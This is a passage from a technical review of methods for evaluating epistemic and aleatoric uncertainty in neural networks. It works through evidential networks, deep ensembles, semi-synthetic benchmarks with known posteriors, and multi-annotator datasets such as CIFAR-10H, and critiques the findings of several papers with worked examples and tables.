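| Inner, no penalty | More spread in the run shown, but a different run on the same data could look very different |

The mismatch appeared at all three sample sizes. The failure outside the training range is unsurprising, because the loss and the penalty are computed only on the training inputs. The network's output for x above 0.5 therefore depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

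The experimenters also measured the mismatch with the Wasserstein-1 distance, the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. They calculated it at 100 evenly spaced inputs for six values of λ from 0 to 0.5. The distance was fairly large both inside and outside the range of the training data, and changing λ did not alter that pattern much.

To check whether longer training would help, 40 networks were trained on the same 1,000 examples, with different random starts and up to 15,000 passes through the data. With an unpenalised outer loss, the two output parameters were still growing at the end, so the spread was still shrinking. With an inner loss, the parameters differed widely from one start to another. A penalty greatly reduced both problems, which supports the view of Jürgens and colleagues that it mainly stabilises training.

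A regression experiment with true function x³ and a constant noise variance of 9 had a similar outcome. The evidential networks' average predictions matched those of the reference networks very closely, but their epistemic uncertainty did not. Checking only the predictions would not have revealed this mismatch.

### Bias counted as noise

Jürgens and colleagues trained one network per dataset, so their reference does not separate the effect of the dataset from that of the random start. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty*, added repeated starts and measured the bias as well. Their 2026 position paper is a later version of the same work. They generated outcomes from

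y = sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³)) + noise, with noise variance x⁴.

The function makes about six waves between x = 0 and x = 0.1, where the standard deviation of the noise is at most 0.01. From x = 0.5 to x = 1 it falls smoothly from 0.64 to 0.13, while the standard deviation of the noise grows from 0.25 to 1. The inputs come from a distribution that favours high values, so only about 3% of them lie below 0.1. A dataset of 100 points has about three there, far too few to trace six waves. The uncertainty is therefore nearly all epistemic below x = 0.1 and mostly aleatoric above x = 0.5.

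For each dataset size (50, 100 and 500 examples), the experimenters drew 20 datasets and trained 10 networks on each. Each network output a mean and a noise variance. As the datasets grew, both components of the variance shrank, but on the left the networks' average prediction remained far from the truth and the networks greatly overestimated the noise.

The loss explains why. At a given input, let f be the true mean, σ² the true noise variance, g the network's predicted mean and v its predicted variance. The usual loss for such a network is the log loss of a normal distribution, which apart from a constant is

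½ log v + (y − g)²/(2v).

To average this over outcomes, we need the average of (y − g)². Writing y − g as (y − f) + (f − g) and squaring gives

E[(y − g)²] = E[(y − f)²] + 2(f − g) E[y − f] + (f − g)².

The first term is σ², and the middle term is zero because the noise averages zero. Calling the result A, we have A = σ² + (f − g)², and the expected loss is ½ log v + A/(2v). Its slope with respect to v is (v − A)/(2v²), which is negative when v is below A and positive when v is above it. The loss is therefore lowest at

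v = σ² + (f − g)².

The fitted noise variance is the true noise variance plus the squared error of the predicted mean. Suppose a network predicts 0 throughout the six waves. Its average squared error there is about 0.5, the average of a squared sine wave, so its fitted noise variance will also be about 0.5, at least 5,000 times the true value. All the members of an ensemble can have this same error, and the ensemble's estimates will then show high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty, the opposite of the correct result.

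The derivation assumes that the outcomes did not influence the predicted mean, but during training the network fits its mean to those same outcomes. If it estimates the mean as the average of four observations, their squared distances from that estimate average only three quarters of σ². If the network memorises its training examples, its noise estimate can fall close to zero. Bias therefore raises the aleatoric estimate while overfitting lowers it, and either effect can be larger. In the wave experiment, bias had the larger effect on the left.

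Jiménez and colleagues considered several published remedies, such as training the mean for a while before the variance. These can shrink the extra term by improving the mean, but they do not remove it. When the researchers grouped the test inputs by bias and by true noise, the aleatoric estimate was furthest from the truth where the bias was high.

Regularisation makes the problem harder to notice. Suppose the true mean is 1, the noise variance is 1 and the predictor averages four observations, so it has no bias and a variance of 0.25. A regularised predictor that halves this average has a variance of 0.0625 but a squared bias of 0.25. Its expected squared error is higher, at 0.3125 instead of 0.25, but a second-order method would report only the variance, which has fallen by three quarters.

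### What an ensemble's disagreement measures

All members of a deep ensemble learn from the same dataset, so their disagreement leaves out the data component of epistemic uncertainty, however many members there are. The earlier predictor, which outputs the frequency of positive labels among four observations, has no random initialization, so a hundred copies trained on the same observations would make identical predictions. Their disagreement would therefore give an epistemic uncertainty of zero, although the prediction has a variance of 0.040 across datasets.

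Jiménez and colleagues compared an ensemble of 10 networks and seven other methods with the reference from their wave experiment. The table shows the epistemic variance averaged over the test inputs. The bootstrap ensemble trains each member on a random sample of 60% of the data. The Gaussian process is a Bayesian model that puts a distribution directly on functions, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples weights from a network's posterior.

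| Method | 100 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reference (200 networks) | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Gaussian process | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Evidential network | 0.003 | 0.013 |
| Variational Bayes | 0.079 | 0.009 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 |

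With 100 examples, the deep ensemble's variance estimate was about a sixth of the reference variance. The estimate was much closer to the reference once Jiménez and colleagues removed the data component, and they concluded that ensembles capture only the procedural component.

That conclusion follows from the definitions, but the missing data component probably does not explain the whole gap. The procedural component was larger than the data component at almost every input, so it must account for at least half of the 0.041 unless a few inputs with an unusually large data component dominate the average. The estimate of 0.007 is well below that. The bootstrap ensemble also varies the data between members, so it should have closed part of the gap, but its estimate was slightly lower than the deep ensemble's. Differences in training may have contributed. The reference networks trained for 500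 passes through the data, while the settings for the ensemble were 50, 250 and 500 passes.

With 100 examples, three of the eight methods averaged above the reference, so the averages do not support the researchers' claim that all the methods' estimates fall systematically below it. The researchers attribute the high Bayesian values to a failure to learn the function, which is plausible. The noise estimates of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo were off by 7.9 on average, although the true standard deviation never exceeds 1. The evidential network matched the reference at 500 examples, but its noise estimates were off by almost 1, so the match is not a success.

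The evidence on bias is stronger. With 100 examples, the deep ensemble's predictions differed from the true function by 0.147 on average, so its mean squared error was at least 0.147², or 0.022, about three times its estimated epistemic variance. With 500 examples, the mean squared error was at least 0.010, and the estimated epistemic variance was 0.004.

### Real data in separate parts

With a very large dataset, a researcher can carry out a partial version of the procedure without a simulation, by cutting the data into non-overlapping parts and treating each as a fresh sample from the data-generating distribution. Jiménez and colleagues did this with New York taxi trips, predicting the logarithm of the duration from 14 input variables. They divided 1.2 million training trips into 100 parts of 12,067 and trained five networks on each.

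The variance of the 500 networks' predictions, averaged over the test trips, was 0.0129, of which 0.0096 was procedural and 0.0033 came from the data. The estimated variance from a deep ensemble trained on 1% of the trips was 0.0083, which is close to the procedural component but about a third below the total. According to the paper's text, the ensemble's estimate fell below the total for about 80% of the test trips, but the caption of the corresponding figure implies 70%.

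The data component may be even smaller than it appears, because averaging five networks leaves some variation between random starts, which is then counted as variation between datasets. Here, the remaining variation would be about a fifth of 0.0096, or 0.0019, which is more than half of the apparent data component.

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, also found that most of the variation in classification came from the random starts. They could not draw fresh datasets, so they imitated them with the bootstrap, retraining the network with random weights on the training examples. They then split the mutual information into a part due to reweighting and a part due to random starts. They agree with Jiménez and colleagues that a deep ensemble captures only the part due to random starts, but they think this explains why ensembles work well, because that part was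 the larger one in their experiments.

Jain and Bates prove that with enough data the bootstrap gives the same mutual information as the correct Bayesian posterior, if the model family contains the truth and training finds the best-fitting parameters. This makes the omission less serious but does not address bias, because under those assumptions a systematic error like the one in the wave experiment cannot occur in the long run. Jiménez and colleagues add that reweighting cannot supply observations that the dataset lacks, such as hairless cats when the training set has none.

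Users normally deploy the ensemble's average prediction, not that of one member. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) shows that averaging m networks divides the procedural variance by m and leaves the data component unchanged. For the taxi networks, an average of ten would have a variance of about 0.0033 + 0.0096/10 = 0.0043. The ensemble's estimate of 0.0083 is too low for a single network. It is also about twice the variance of the average, because disagreement among members mostly measures variation that averaging has already removed.

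Splitting a dataset gives the reference for networks trained on one part, not on the whole dataset, and the parts must be large enough to train on. A hundred parts of a 50,000-image collection would have 500 images each. Splitting also leaves the bias unknown, because nobody knows the true function for taxi trips. Jiménez and colleagues approximated the true noise with the average noise estimate of five networks trained on all 1.2 million trips. By their own argument, that estimate includes any error the five networks share. It averaged 0.1218, compared with 0.1222 for the ensemble trained on 1% of the data, so a hundred times more data revealed almost no hidden bias overall. The gap was larger for trips on which the predictions were worse.

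### How much the simulations can settle

Jürgens and colleagues concede that the reference depends on the network design, the loss and the optimisation algorithm, and do not treat it as the true epistemic uncertainty. They propose it as the distribution one should expect when the evidential network and the reference networks use compatible designs and training. The comparison therefore tests whether a method can predict how much networks of its own kind would vary. A network that always predicts 50% regardless of its data passes easily, because retraining never changes its prediction. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* uses the same three parts (training variability, data variability and model bias) and cautions that they are not strictly separable, since changing the dataset size can also make training more or less stable.

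Measuring the bias, as Jiménez and colleagues do, prevents networks that ignore their data from passing the check, but a mismatch with the reference is still not always an error. A correct Bayesian learner's uncertainty depends on the dataset it actually received, so it can differ from an average over datasets, as in the example of four observations. Small discrepancies are therefore hard to interpret, but most discrepancies in the simulations were large, and some networks' reported spread was close to zero.

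Another objection is that results on problems with one input variable are weak evidence about photographs or medical records. Jiménez and colleagues reply that if the estimates are unreliable in such a simple setting, they are unlikely to be reliable on high-dimensional data. The reply is reasonable when the claim is that a method separates the two uncertainties in general, since one clear failure refutes that claim. But it does not show how often the failure occurs in practice, and the taxi result suggests that the average effect can be small.

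The wave problem is also harder than its single input suggests. With three points among six waves, rapid oscillation looks the same as noise, much as fixed labels look the same as coin tosses when each photograph has only one label. No method could have recovered the low noise level from those data alone. A good method would have spread its second-order distribution over both small and large noise levels and over many functions. The deep ensemble was too confident, but it could not have been expected to find the waves.

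For safety-critical uses, Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds, assessing bias separately through held-out validation or domain expertise, and combining several methods. But the estimates are not reliable lower bounds, since the Laplace approximation gave a hundred times the reference variance in their experiment. Held-out validation also cannot separate bias from noise unless the developer has repeated outcomes for the same input or independent knowledge of the noise, such as the known precision of a measuring instrument.

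## Benchmarks with real inputs and generated outcomes

A benchmark can keep the inputs of a real table and replace its outcomes with generated ones. Real inputs matter because results on problems with one input variable are weak evidence about real tables, which have many columns and uneven coverage. Using the real outcomes too would bring back the problem of having one label per input. The experimenter instead draws a function at random from a chosen prior, calculates its value for every row and adds noise of a chosen size. The true aleatoric uncertainty at each row is the variance of that noise. Because the experimenter also knows the prior, Bayes' rule gives the correct posterior over functions, and so the true epistemic uncertainty.

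Suppose the function's value at one input has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, the noise variance is 0.3, and three outcomes at that input average 1.1. Precision is one divided by variance, and the posterior precision is the sum of 1 from the prior and 3/0.3 = 10 from the outcomes. The posterior variance is therefore 1/11, or 0.091, and the posterior mean is 1.1 × 10/11 = 1.0. If a network trained on these outcomes predicts 0.8, its posterior regret is 0.091 + (0.8 − 1.0)² = 0.131. A Gaussian process does this calculation for all inputs together, so outcomes at similar inputs also affect the posterior.

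### Earlier experiments with known answers

Earlier researchers usually knew the true value of only one of the two uncertainties. Caldeira and Nord (2020), in *Deeply Uncertain*, simulated a pendulum, for which standard error propagation gives the aleatoric uncertainty. Their networks estimated the strength of gravity, g = 4π²L/T², from the pendulum's length L, ten measurements of its period T and two irrelevant quantities. If each period measurement has an error of 5%, the average of ten has an error of about 1.6%, and squaring the average doubles the error to about 3.2%. Combined with a 2% error in the length, this gives an uncertainty of about 3.7% in g.

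Caldeira and Nord tested a deep ensemble, a Bayesian network and a version of dropout that learns its own dropout rate. When the noise in the training measurements varied only between 1% and 5%, all three methods gave every pendulum the same relative uncertainty, so the correlation with the true values was close to zero. When the noise varied between 1% and 20%, the correlation rose to between 0.72 and 0.84. They warn that a calibration check can look very good even when a model gives every input the same relative uncertainty.

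They had no true value for the epistemic uncertainty, so they checked only whether the estimates rose for pendulums outside the training range. The ensemble's and the Bayesian network's estimates rose, but much less than their errors did. The dropout estimate stayed at zero for most inputs.

Other researchers estimated epistemic uncertainty with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which approximates a network's posterior closely but takes too much computation for large networks. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) includes a small test in which a network with random weights generated the outcomes, and the sampler's prior was the distribution those weights were drawn from. Two independent runs gave similar results, with low uncertainty near the data and high uncertainty elsewhere.

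*Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* (2023) also treats the sampler's answer as the truth, for points that form two interlocking crescents. Every existing method it compares missed the epistemic uncertainty far from the boundary between the classes. But the crescents did not come from the network's prior, so the sampler's answer was correct only for someone who believed that prior. Researchers still use the sampler as the standard on small problems, for example in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026).

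Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, generated data from a simple random network and scored joint predictions for many inputs. Some popular Bayesian methods predicted single outcomes accurately but did poorly on joint predictions. Joint predictions depend on uncertainty shared across outcomes, just as predicting ten tosses of a coin together depends on uncertainty about its bias.

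### How the benchmark works

Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues combined known noise with a known posterior in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They took the inputs from 13 public tables on subjects such as diamonds, concrete and wine, with 4 to 21 columns and 908 to 53,940 rows.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Prior over functions | Gaussian process; sum of 200 regression trees, which gives functions with sudden steps; small neural network with random weights, which gives smooth functions |
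| Noise | Constant; rising steadily in one direction; high in two separate regions; jumping at a boundary |
| Coverage | Training rows from the whole table; no training rows from the fifth of the table furthest from its centre |

There are 312 tasks across the 13 tables. The researchers generated each task ten times, with a new function and training set each time. The training sets had 336 to 4,771 rows, and noise made up 17% to 30% of the outcome variance.

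The posterior is exact for the Gaussian process, but the other two priors require sampling, so the accuracy of the ground truth depends on the sampler. Wizgall and colleagues checked the accuracy by calculating how often the middle 90% of the posterior contained the function they had drawn. It did so 90% of the time for all three priors.

They compared 17 methods, including Bayesian linear regression, Gaussian processes, tree ensembles and neural networks. They tuned each method for every task by how well it predicted held-out outcomes. That score depends only on total uncertainty, so tuning did not reward any particular split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Each method then estimated the aleatoric and epistemic variance for up to 1,500 unseen rows, and they calculated the rank correlation of each estimate with the true values. For epistemic uncertainty, their main target was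 posterior regret.

### Which methods came closest

The average rank correlation with the truth ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic estimates and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric estimates. The variational latent Gaussian process (VLGP) and the heteroscedastic spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP-Het) came closest on both. VLGP learns one function for the mean and another for the noise level. SNGP-Het puts an approximate Gaussian process on top of a neural network and limits each layer so that inputs that are far apart stay apart inside the network.

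This limit, called spectral normalization, seems to matter. Deep kernel learning also puts a Gaussian process on a network but lacks the limit, and it reached only 0.38 for epistemic uncertainty, against 0.65 for SNGP-Het. Without the limit, a network can map unfamiliar inputs to the same internal features as training inputs, so the output layer treats them the same way. Adding the limit to four other single-network methods raised their correlations by about 0.1, but it did not help ensembles or dropout.

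The evidential network and DEUP, which uses a second network to predict the first one's errors, performed worst. DEUP was at a disadvantage because it has to subtract the noise from the predicted error, and with one outcome per row the researchers could give it only a single average noise level. Suppose the regret is 0.05 at two inputs whose noise variances are 0.1 and 0.5. Even perfect error predictions would be 0.15 and 0.55, so subtracting the same constant from both would give the noisier input a higher epistemic estimate.

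Every method's epistemic estimate followed the posterior variance more closely than the posterior regret. The two targets differ by the deployment gap between the prediction and the posterior mean. Most methods estimate epistemic uncertainty from the spread of their own candidate predictions, which does not measure how far the average candidate is from the posterior mean. In the example above, a network that predicts 0.8 could estimate the variance as exactly 0.091 and still omit the 0.04 from its own error. A developer who could calculate the gap at each input would correct the prediction and remove the gap.

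The estimates agreed only weakly with the actual regret, but this is not strong evidence against the methods. If the prediction equals the posterior mean, the actual regret is the posterior variance multiplied by the square of a random draw from a standard normal distribution. If the logarithm of the posterior variance also has a standard deviation of 1 across the inputs, its correlation with the logarithm of the actual regret is only about 0.4, so even a method that estimated the posterior variance perfectly would show a low correlation.

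The scores also don't measure whether the estimates are the right size. Wizgall and colleagues chose rank correlation because many applications need only an ordering, and because the scale of the risk depends on the loss. They plan to release the posterior draws, which other researchers could use to calculate errors in size.

### How much correlation is too much

The true values also show how strongly the two uncertainties should be correlated. The rank correlation between the true aleatoric uncertainty and the posterior variance averaged 0.42. Part of that correlation is unavoidable, since raising the noise variance in the example from 0.3 to 0.9 raises the posterior variance from 0.091 to 0.231. *Uncertainty Quantification in Scientific Machine Learning* (2022) reports that the epistemic uncertainty from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also rose when the noise increased or the dataset shrank. Dropout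 did not show this pattern consistently.

Wizgall and colleagues therefore measure excess entanglement:

excess entanglement = correlation between the two estimates − correlation between the two true values.

A positive value means that a method's estimates rise and fall together more than they should. The result depends on which definition of epistemic uncertainty is used to calculate the true value.

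| Method | Correlation between its estimates | Excess, posterior variance | Excess, posterior regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential boosted trees | 1.00 | +0.58 | +0.71 |
| Evidential network | 0.57 | +0.15 | +0.35 |
| VLGP | 0.51 | +0.09 | +0.21 |
| SNGP-Het | 0.46 | +0.04 | +0.17 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.36 | −0.07 | +0.10 |

The evidential results follow largely from the formulas. These methods output several parameters, including one called ν, and calculate

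epistemic = aleatoric / ν.

The two estimates therefore rank the inputs the same way unless ν varies a lot, and for the boosted trees ν hardly changed the ranking. The training penalty makes the estimates even harder to separate, because it pushes ν down most where the noise is high, which raises the epistemic estimate there.

Wizgall and colleagues conclude that entanglement is less severe than Mucsányi and colleagues reported, at least when posterior variance is the target. This is convincing for the ensembles and SNGP-Het, whose estimates are about as correlated as the true values. It is less convincing as a reply to Mucsányi and colleagues, who found correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 on ImageNet. A true correlation of 0.42 is too low to explain those figures, and they come from classification, where the true correlation may be different.

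Low excess entanglement does not mean that the uncertainty estimates are accurate either. The deep ensemble had less excess entanglement than VLGP and SNGP-Het, but its epistemic estimates were further from the truth.

### Red wine and white wine

Wizgall and colleagues also used the benchmark to test directly whether detecting unfamiliar inputs is a good substitute for knowing the true epistemic uncertainty. They trained the methods on eleven chemical measurements of white wines, with outcomes generated as before. They then checked whether the epistemic estimates were higher for red wines than for unseen white wines.

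Red wines are so chemically different that distance from the training data detects almost all of them. The researchers therefore ran a harder version with red and white wines at equal distances from the training data. These red wines differ from the white ones mainly in their combinations of measurements, such as low sulphur dioxide with high acidity. The table shows the chance that a red wine gets a higher score than a white one.

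| Score | All wines | Equal distances |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the training data | 98% | 54% |
| VLGP | 98% | 53% |
| SNGP-Het | 98% | 55% |
| Deep ensemble | 97% | 67% |
| Evidential network | 48% | 57% |
| True posterior variance (Gaussian-process tasks only) | 99% | 64% |
| Classifier trained to tell red from white | 99.7% | 95% |

With all the wines, ranking the methods by detection gave a similar order to ranking them by agreement with the true posterior regret (rank correlation about 0.78). With equal distances, the correlation fell to about 0.28, and to about zero when the target was posterior variance instead of regret.

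The true posterior variance detected only 64% in the harder version, while the trained classifier reached 95%. A perfect epistemic estimate would therefore get a mediocre score on this test, because many red wines lie in regions where the data already determine the function.

The harder version did expose a weakness, though. In the Gaussian-process tasks, the true posterior variance was 36% higher for red wines than for white. The ensemble's estimate was 49% higher for the reds, but VLGP's was only 5% higher and SNGP-Het's was 15% lower. Among white wines, however, VLGP and SNGP-Het tracked the true variance much more closely than the ensemble did. The main benchmark would probably not reveal this weakness, because its coverage test withholds only rows far from the centre of the table. The wine test is a single example, with about 134 wines of each colour in the harder version, so it cannot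 show how common the problem is.

### The assumed prior

The posterior is known only because the benchmark assumes a prior. Suppose someone analyses the same three outcomes, which average 1.1, with a prior variance of 0.1 instead of 1. The posterior precision is then 10 + 10 = 20, so the posterior variance is 0.05 instead of 0.091 and the posterior mean is 0.55 instead of 1.0. Both calculations are correct, and nobody can tell from the outcomes alone which prior is right. For real diamonds or wines, nobody drew the function from a known prior, so the benchmark's true epistemic uncertainty applies to the generated task, not to the original table.

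Wizgall and colleagues used Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical, to measure how well the rankings of the methods agreed under three different priors. W was 0.81 for epistemic and 0.93 for aleatoric estimates, which corresponds to average rank correlations of about 0.72 and 0.90 between pairs of priors. The top three methods for epistemic uncertainty (VLGP, SNGP-Het and an ordinary Gaussian process) and the bottom two were the same under every prior.

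The order in between depended on the prior, because methods did better when the functions came from a prior like their own. A matching prior moved the Gaussian-process methods and the neural networks up by less than one place out of 17, but it moved the tree methods up by almost four, from an average rank of 12.8 under the other priors to 9.0 under the tree prior. The benchmark is probably reliable for choosing between VLGP and an evidential network, but a different prior could change the choice between trees and neural networks. Two of the three priors mostly produce smooth functions, which may put the tree methods at a disadvantage.

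The ranking of methods on such a benchmark can depend on the formula that generates the outcomes, as research on treatment effects shows. A treatment effect is the difference between a patient's outcomes with and without treatment. Only one of the two ever happens, so studies of treatment effects also use real inputs with generated outcomes. *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?* (Curth and van der Schaar, 2021) examined a popular benchmark built on the records of 747 premature infants, on which neural networks had beaten random forests. Changing one formula in the generator, so that the treatment effect became a simple linear function, reversed almost all the conclusions about which methods were better.

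*Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (Panagopoulos, 2026) compared how methods ranked on 112 datasets with generated outcomes and on five real datasets, and found that the rankings did not carry over. One pair of datasets had identical inputs and treatments across almost 14 million rows and differed only in outcomes. Several methods did well on both, but the best method changed. A benchmark with realistic inputs can therefore still rank methods differently from real data. We can't tell from this which ranking was right, because the true effects in real data are unknown.

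*RealCause* (2020) recommends fitting the generator to real outcomes. Wizgall and colleagues partly do this by fitting the Gaussian-process prior for each table to its original outcomes. But one outcome per row is not enough to separate noise from a rough function, so the fitted split between the two still depends on what kinds of function the modeller allows. Testing more kinds of generator is a more modest remedy. *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* (2026), which also generates outcomes for 13 real tables, uses four families of functions and includes heavy-tailed and nearly constant outcomes.

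The reference posterior also takes the noise variance at every training row as given, while the methods have to estimate it from the outcomes. A correct Bayesian learner without that information would usually be more uncertain about the function than the reference posterior, so part of the gap between the methods and a perfect score may be unavoidable.

All 312 tasks are regression tasks with normally distributed noise that does not depend on the function, so the true aleatoric uncertainty is easy to define. In classification, the function is the set of class probabilities, so a learner that is unsure of the function is also unsure how random the labels are. The aleatoric target would then be an average over the posterior, which could change with the training sample and the prior. The benchmark therefore gives no direct evidence about the entropy split for image classification, the subject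 of most of the dispute over separating the two uncertainties.

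## Repeated human labels as a substitute for the true distribution

Researchers can ask many people to label the same real photograph instead of generating outcomes. If 45 of 50 people label a photograph "cat" and 5 label it "dog", the frequencies 0.9 and 0.1 can stand in for p\*(y|x). Two labels per photograph are enough to estimate averages over many photographs, but measuring the uncertainty of a single photograph takes far more labels.

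### Datasets with many votes per image

The best-known dataset of this kind is CIFAR-10H. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) had 2,571 people on a crowdsourcing site each sort 200 images from the CIFAR-10 test set into its ten classes. They discarded the answers of 14 people who did badly on obvious images, which left 511,400 judgements, or about 51 for each of the 10,000 images. They chose CIFAR-10 partly because its images are only 32 pixels wide, and people rarely disagree about sharp photographs.

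In *Is one annotation enough?*, Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues (2022) collected ten datasets, known as the DCIC suite. The table lists the nine real datasets, including CIFAR-10H, and omits the one that contains drawn shapes. Agreement is the average share of votes that match an image's most common label.

| Dataset | Content | Images | Votes per image | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | Animals and vehicles | 10,000 | 51 | 95% |
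| Plankton | Underwater plankton | 12,280 | 24 | 93% |
| Turkey | Injuries to turkeys | 8,040 | 15 | 92% |
| Treeversity#1 | Plants, one tag per person | 9,489 | 15 | 89% |
| MiceBone | Collagen fibres in mice | 7,240 | 15 | 85% |
| Benthic | Life on the sea floor | 4,867 | 5 | 83% |
| QualityMRI | Quality of medical scans | 310 | 100 | 72% |
| Treeversity#6 | Plants, up to six tags per person | 9,826 | 35 | 67% |
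| Pig | Injuries to pigs' tails | 10,237 | 7 | 65% |

A further dataset, APPA-REAL, has a numerical outcome. It contains photographs of faces, and several people guessed the age of each person shown.

### From votes to aleatoric uncertainty and regret

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) use all of these datasets except the drawn shapes as their main test in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*. They treat the vote frequencies as the true distribution p and compare them with the network's prediction q to calculate each image's aleatoric uncertainty and regret under several losses. Suppose the votes give 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog, and the network gives cat a probability of 0.55.

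| Loss | Aleatoric uncertainty | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | Entropy of p: 0.47 bits | D(p, q): 0.42 bits |
| Squared error, summed over classes | 1 − Σ p(y)²: 0.18 | Σ (q(y) − p(y))²: 0.245 |
| Zero-one loss | 1 − highest p(y): 0.1 | 0, because the network still picks "cat" |

For ages, the error measure is the absolute error, so the best prediction is the median vote. Suppose five people guess 28, 30, 31, 33 and 38. The median, 31, is off by 2.6 years on average. A network that predicts 34 is off by 3.6 years on average, so its regret is one year, although its prediction is three years from the median.

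The regret calculated this way includes error from every source, such as too little data, an unsuitable network or incomplete training, and the votes cannot be used to separate these sources.

### Four tasks, different rankings

Paplhám and colleagues tested fourteen methods, including deep ensembles, dropout and evidential networks. Their regret task builds on Franc and Paplham's rule that a predictor should decline to answer where its expected regret is too high. They sort the test images from lowest to highest by a method's epistemic estimate. The network answers the first image, then the first two, and so on until it answers all of them. At each step they calculate the average regret on the answered images. The method's score is the mean of these averages, rescaled so that the best possible order scores 0 and a random order scores 1.

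They ranked the same methods on three other tasks: detecting unfamiliar inputs, active learning, and selective prediction. Selective prediction follows the same procedure as the regret task, but its score uses the whole expected loss on the answered images, including the aleatoric part. The table shows how well the ranking by regret agreed with the other rankings under log loss (absolute error for APPA-REAL). "Near" inputs resemble the training images, and "far" inputs do not.

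| Rank correlation of the regret ranking with | CIFAR-10H | DCIC, median | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting near inputs | 0.18 | – | 0.64 |
| Detecting far inputs | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Regret ranking from another random seed | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

The DCIC medians leave out three datasets (QualityMRI, Plankton and Turkey) on which two random seeds gave regret rankings that did not agree significantly.

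Of the fourteen methods tested on CIFAR-10H, the deep ensemble ranked first in both active learning and detecting near inputs, but eighth in finding its own regret. DDU, which measures how unusual an image is in the network's internal representation, ranked first in detecting far inputs and second to last in active learning. On the DCIC datasets, where fifteen methods were tested, DDU was the best detector on average but ranked fourteenth on regret. Someone who chose a method by its detection score would often get one that is poor at finding the network's own errors.

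The correlations of 0.18 and 0.04 are imprecise because they come from only fourteen methods. At that sample size, a rank correlation below 0.53 cannot be distinguished from zero, so these values could still reflect a moderate relationship. They also depend on the loss. Under squared error and zero-one loss, the agreement between regret and detection on CIFAR-10H ranged from 0.22 to 0.53. The regret rankings under different losses agreed only weakly (0.25 to 0.44), and the evidential network ranked first under log loss but thirteenth under squared error.

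A network can have a good regret score and still have large regret, because the score compares each network with the best ordering of its own errors. The evidential network had the best score under log loss, but its regret on the answered images, averaged over all steps, was 0.81 nats, compared with 0.14 for the deep ensemble, so a user would normally prefer the ensemble.

Paplhám and colleagues also used the true regret to choose which images to label. On the DCIC datasets, standard scores from the same network, such as the entropy of its prediction, did better than the true regret in 79 of 81 comparisons. The true regret did about as well as random choice when each label was a full set of votes, and usually did worse when it was a single label. On APPA-REAL, the true regret did better than random choice for every method, but for ten of the fourteen methods, the method's own epistemic or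 total estimate did better than the true regret. These results agree with the earlier argument that the value of a label depends on how many other predictions it improves.

### The best rule for declining

A predictor that may decline to answer could aim for a low total loss, a low regret, or some compromise. Paplhám and colleagues prove that every such compromise has the same kind of solution. Suppose a developer wants to answer as many inputs as possible while limiting both the loss and the regret on the answered inputs. The best rule is to answer when

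(1 − λ) × aleatoric + λ × epistemic ≤ τ,

where both uncertainties are the true ones and λ lies between ½ and 1. The limits the developer sets determine λ and the threshold τ.

The proof gives each limit a price. Let A be the aleatoric uncertainty at an input and E the regret, so that the expected loss is A + E. Let a be the price of a unit of loss and b the price of a unit of regret, and count each answered input as worth 1. Answering pays if

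a(A + E) + bE < 1, which is the same as aA + (a + b)E < 1.

Dividing by 2a + b makes the two weights add to 1 and gives λ = (a + b)/(2a + b). In selective prediction, only the loss matters, so b is zero and λ is ½. In the regret task, only the regret matters, so a is zero and λ is 1. The epistemic part never gets less weight than the aleatoric part, because regret is also part of the loss. The theorem assumes that ties have probability zero, which fails for zero-one loss because the regret is exactly zero on most images.

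Suppose the votes on a blurred photograph split evenly between two labels and the network gives each a probability of 50%, so A is 1 bit and E is 0. Suppose also that everyone recognises a hairless cat, but the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.55, so A is 0 and E is 0.86 bits. With λ = ½, the blurred photograph scores higher (0.5 against 0.43), so the network should decline it first. When λ is above about 0.54, the network should decline the hairless cat first.

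A method that estimated both parts correctly could therefore handle every compromise by changing one weight. The Pareto gap measures how far a method falls short of this. Each choice of λ and τ gives the share of inputs answered, the average loss on them and the average regret on them. These triples form a surface on which none of the three can improve unless another gets worse. Paplhám and colleagues build a second surface from weighted sums of a method's aleatoric and epistemic estimates, and measure how far it falls short of the first. A gap of 0 means that the method matches the best possible rule, and a gap of 1 corresponds to answering images in random order. They choose the weights on the test images, which favours the method.

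If a method's two estimates contain different information, a weighted sum of them should do clearly better than the best single estimate. On CIFAR-10H, the weighted sum reduced the gap by only 6% for the median method, and on every other dataset except QualityMRI by 3% to 9%. On QualityMRI it reduced the gap by 38%, but that dataset has just 310 images, and its regret rankings changed completely with the random seed.

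### Why these datasets can rarely test a split

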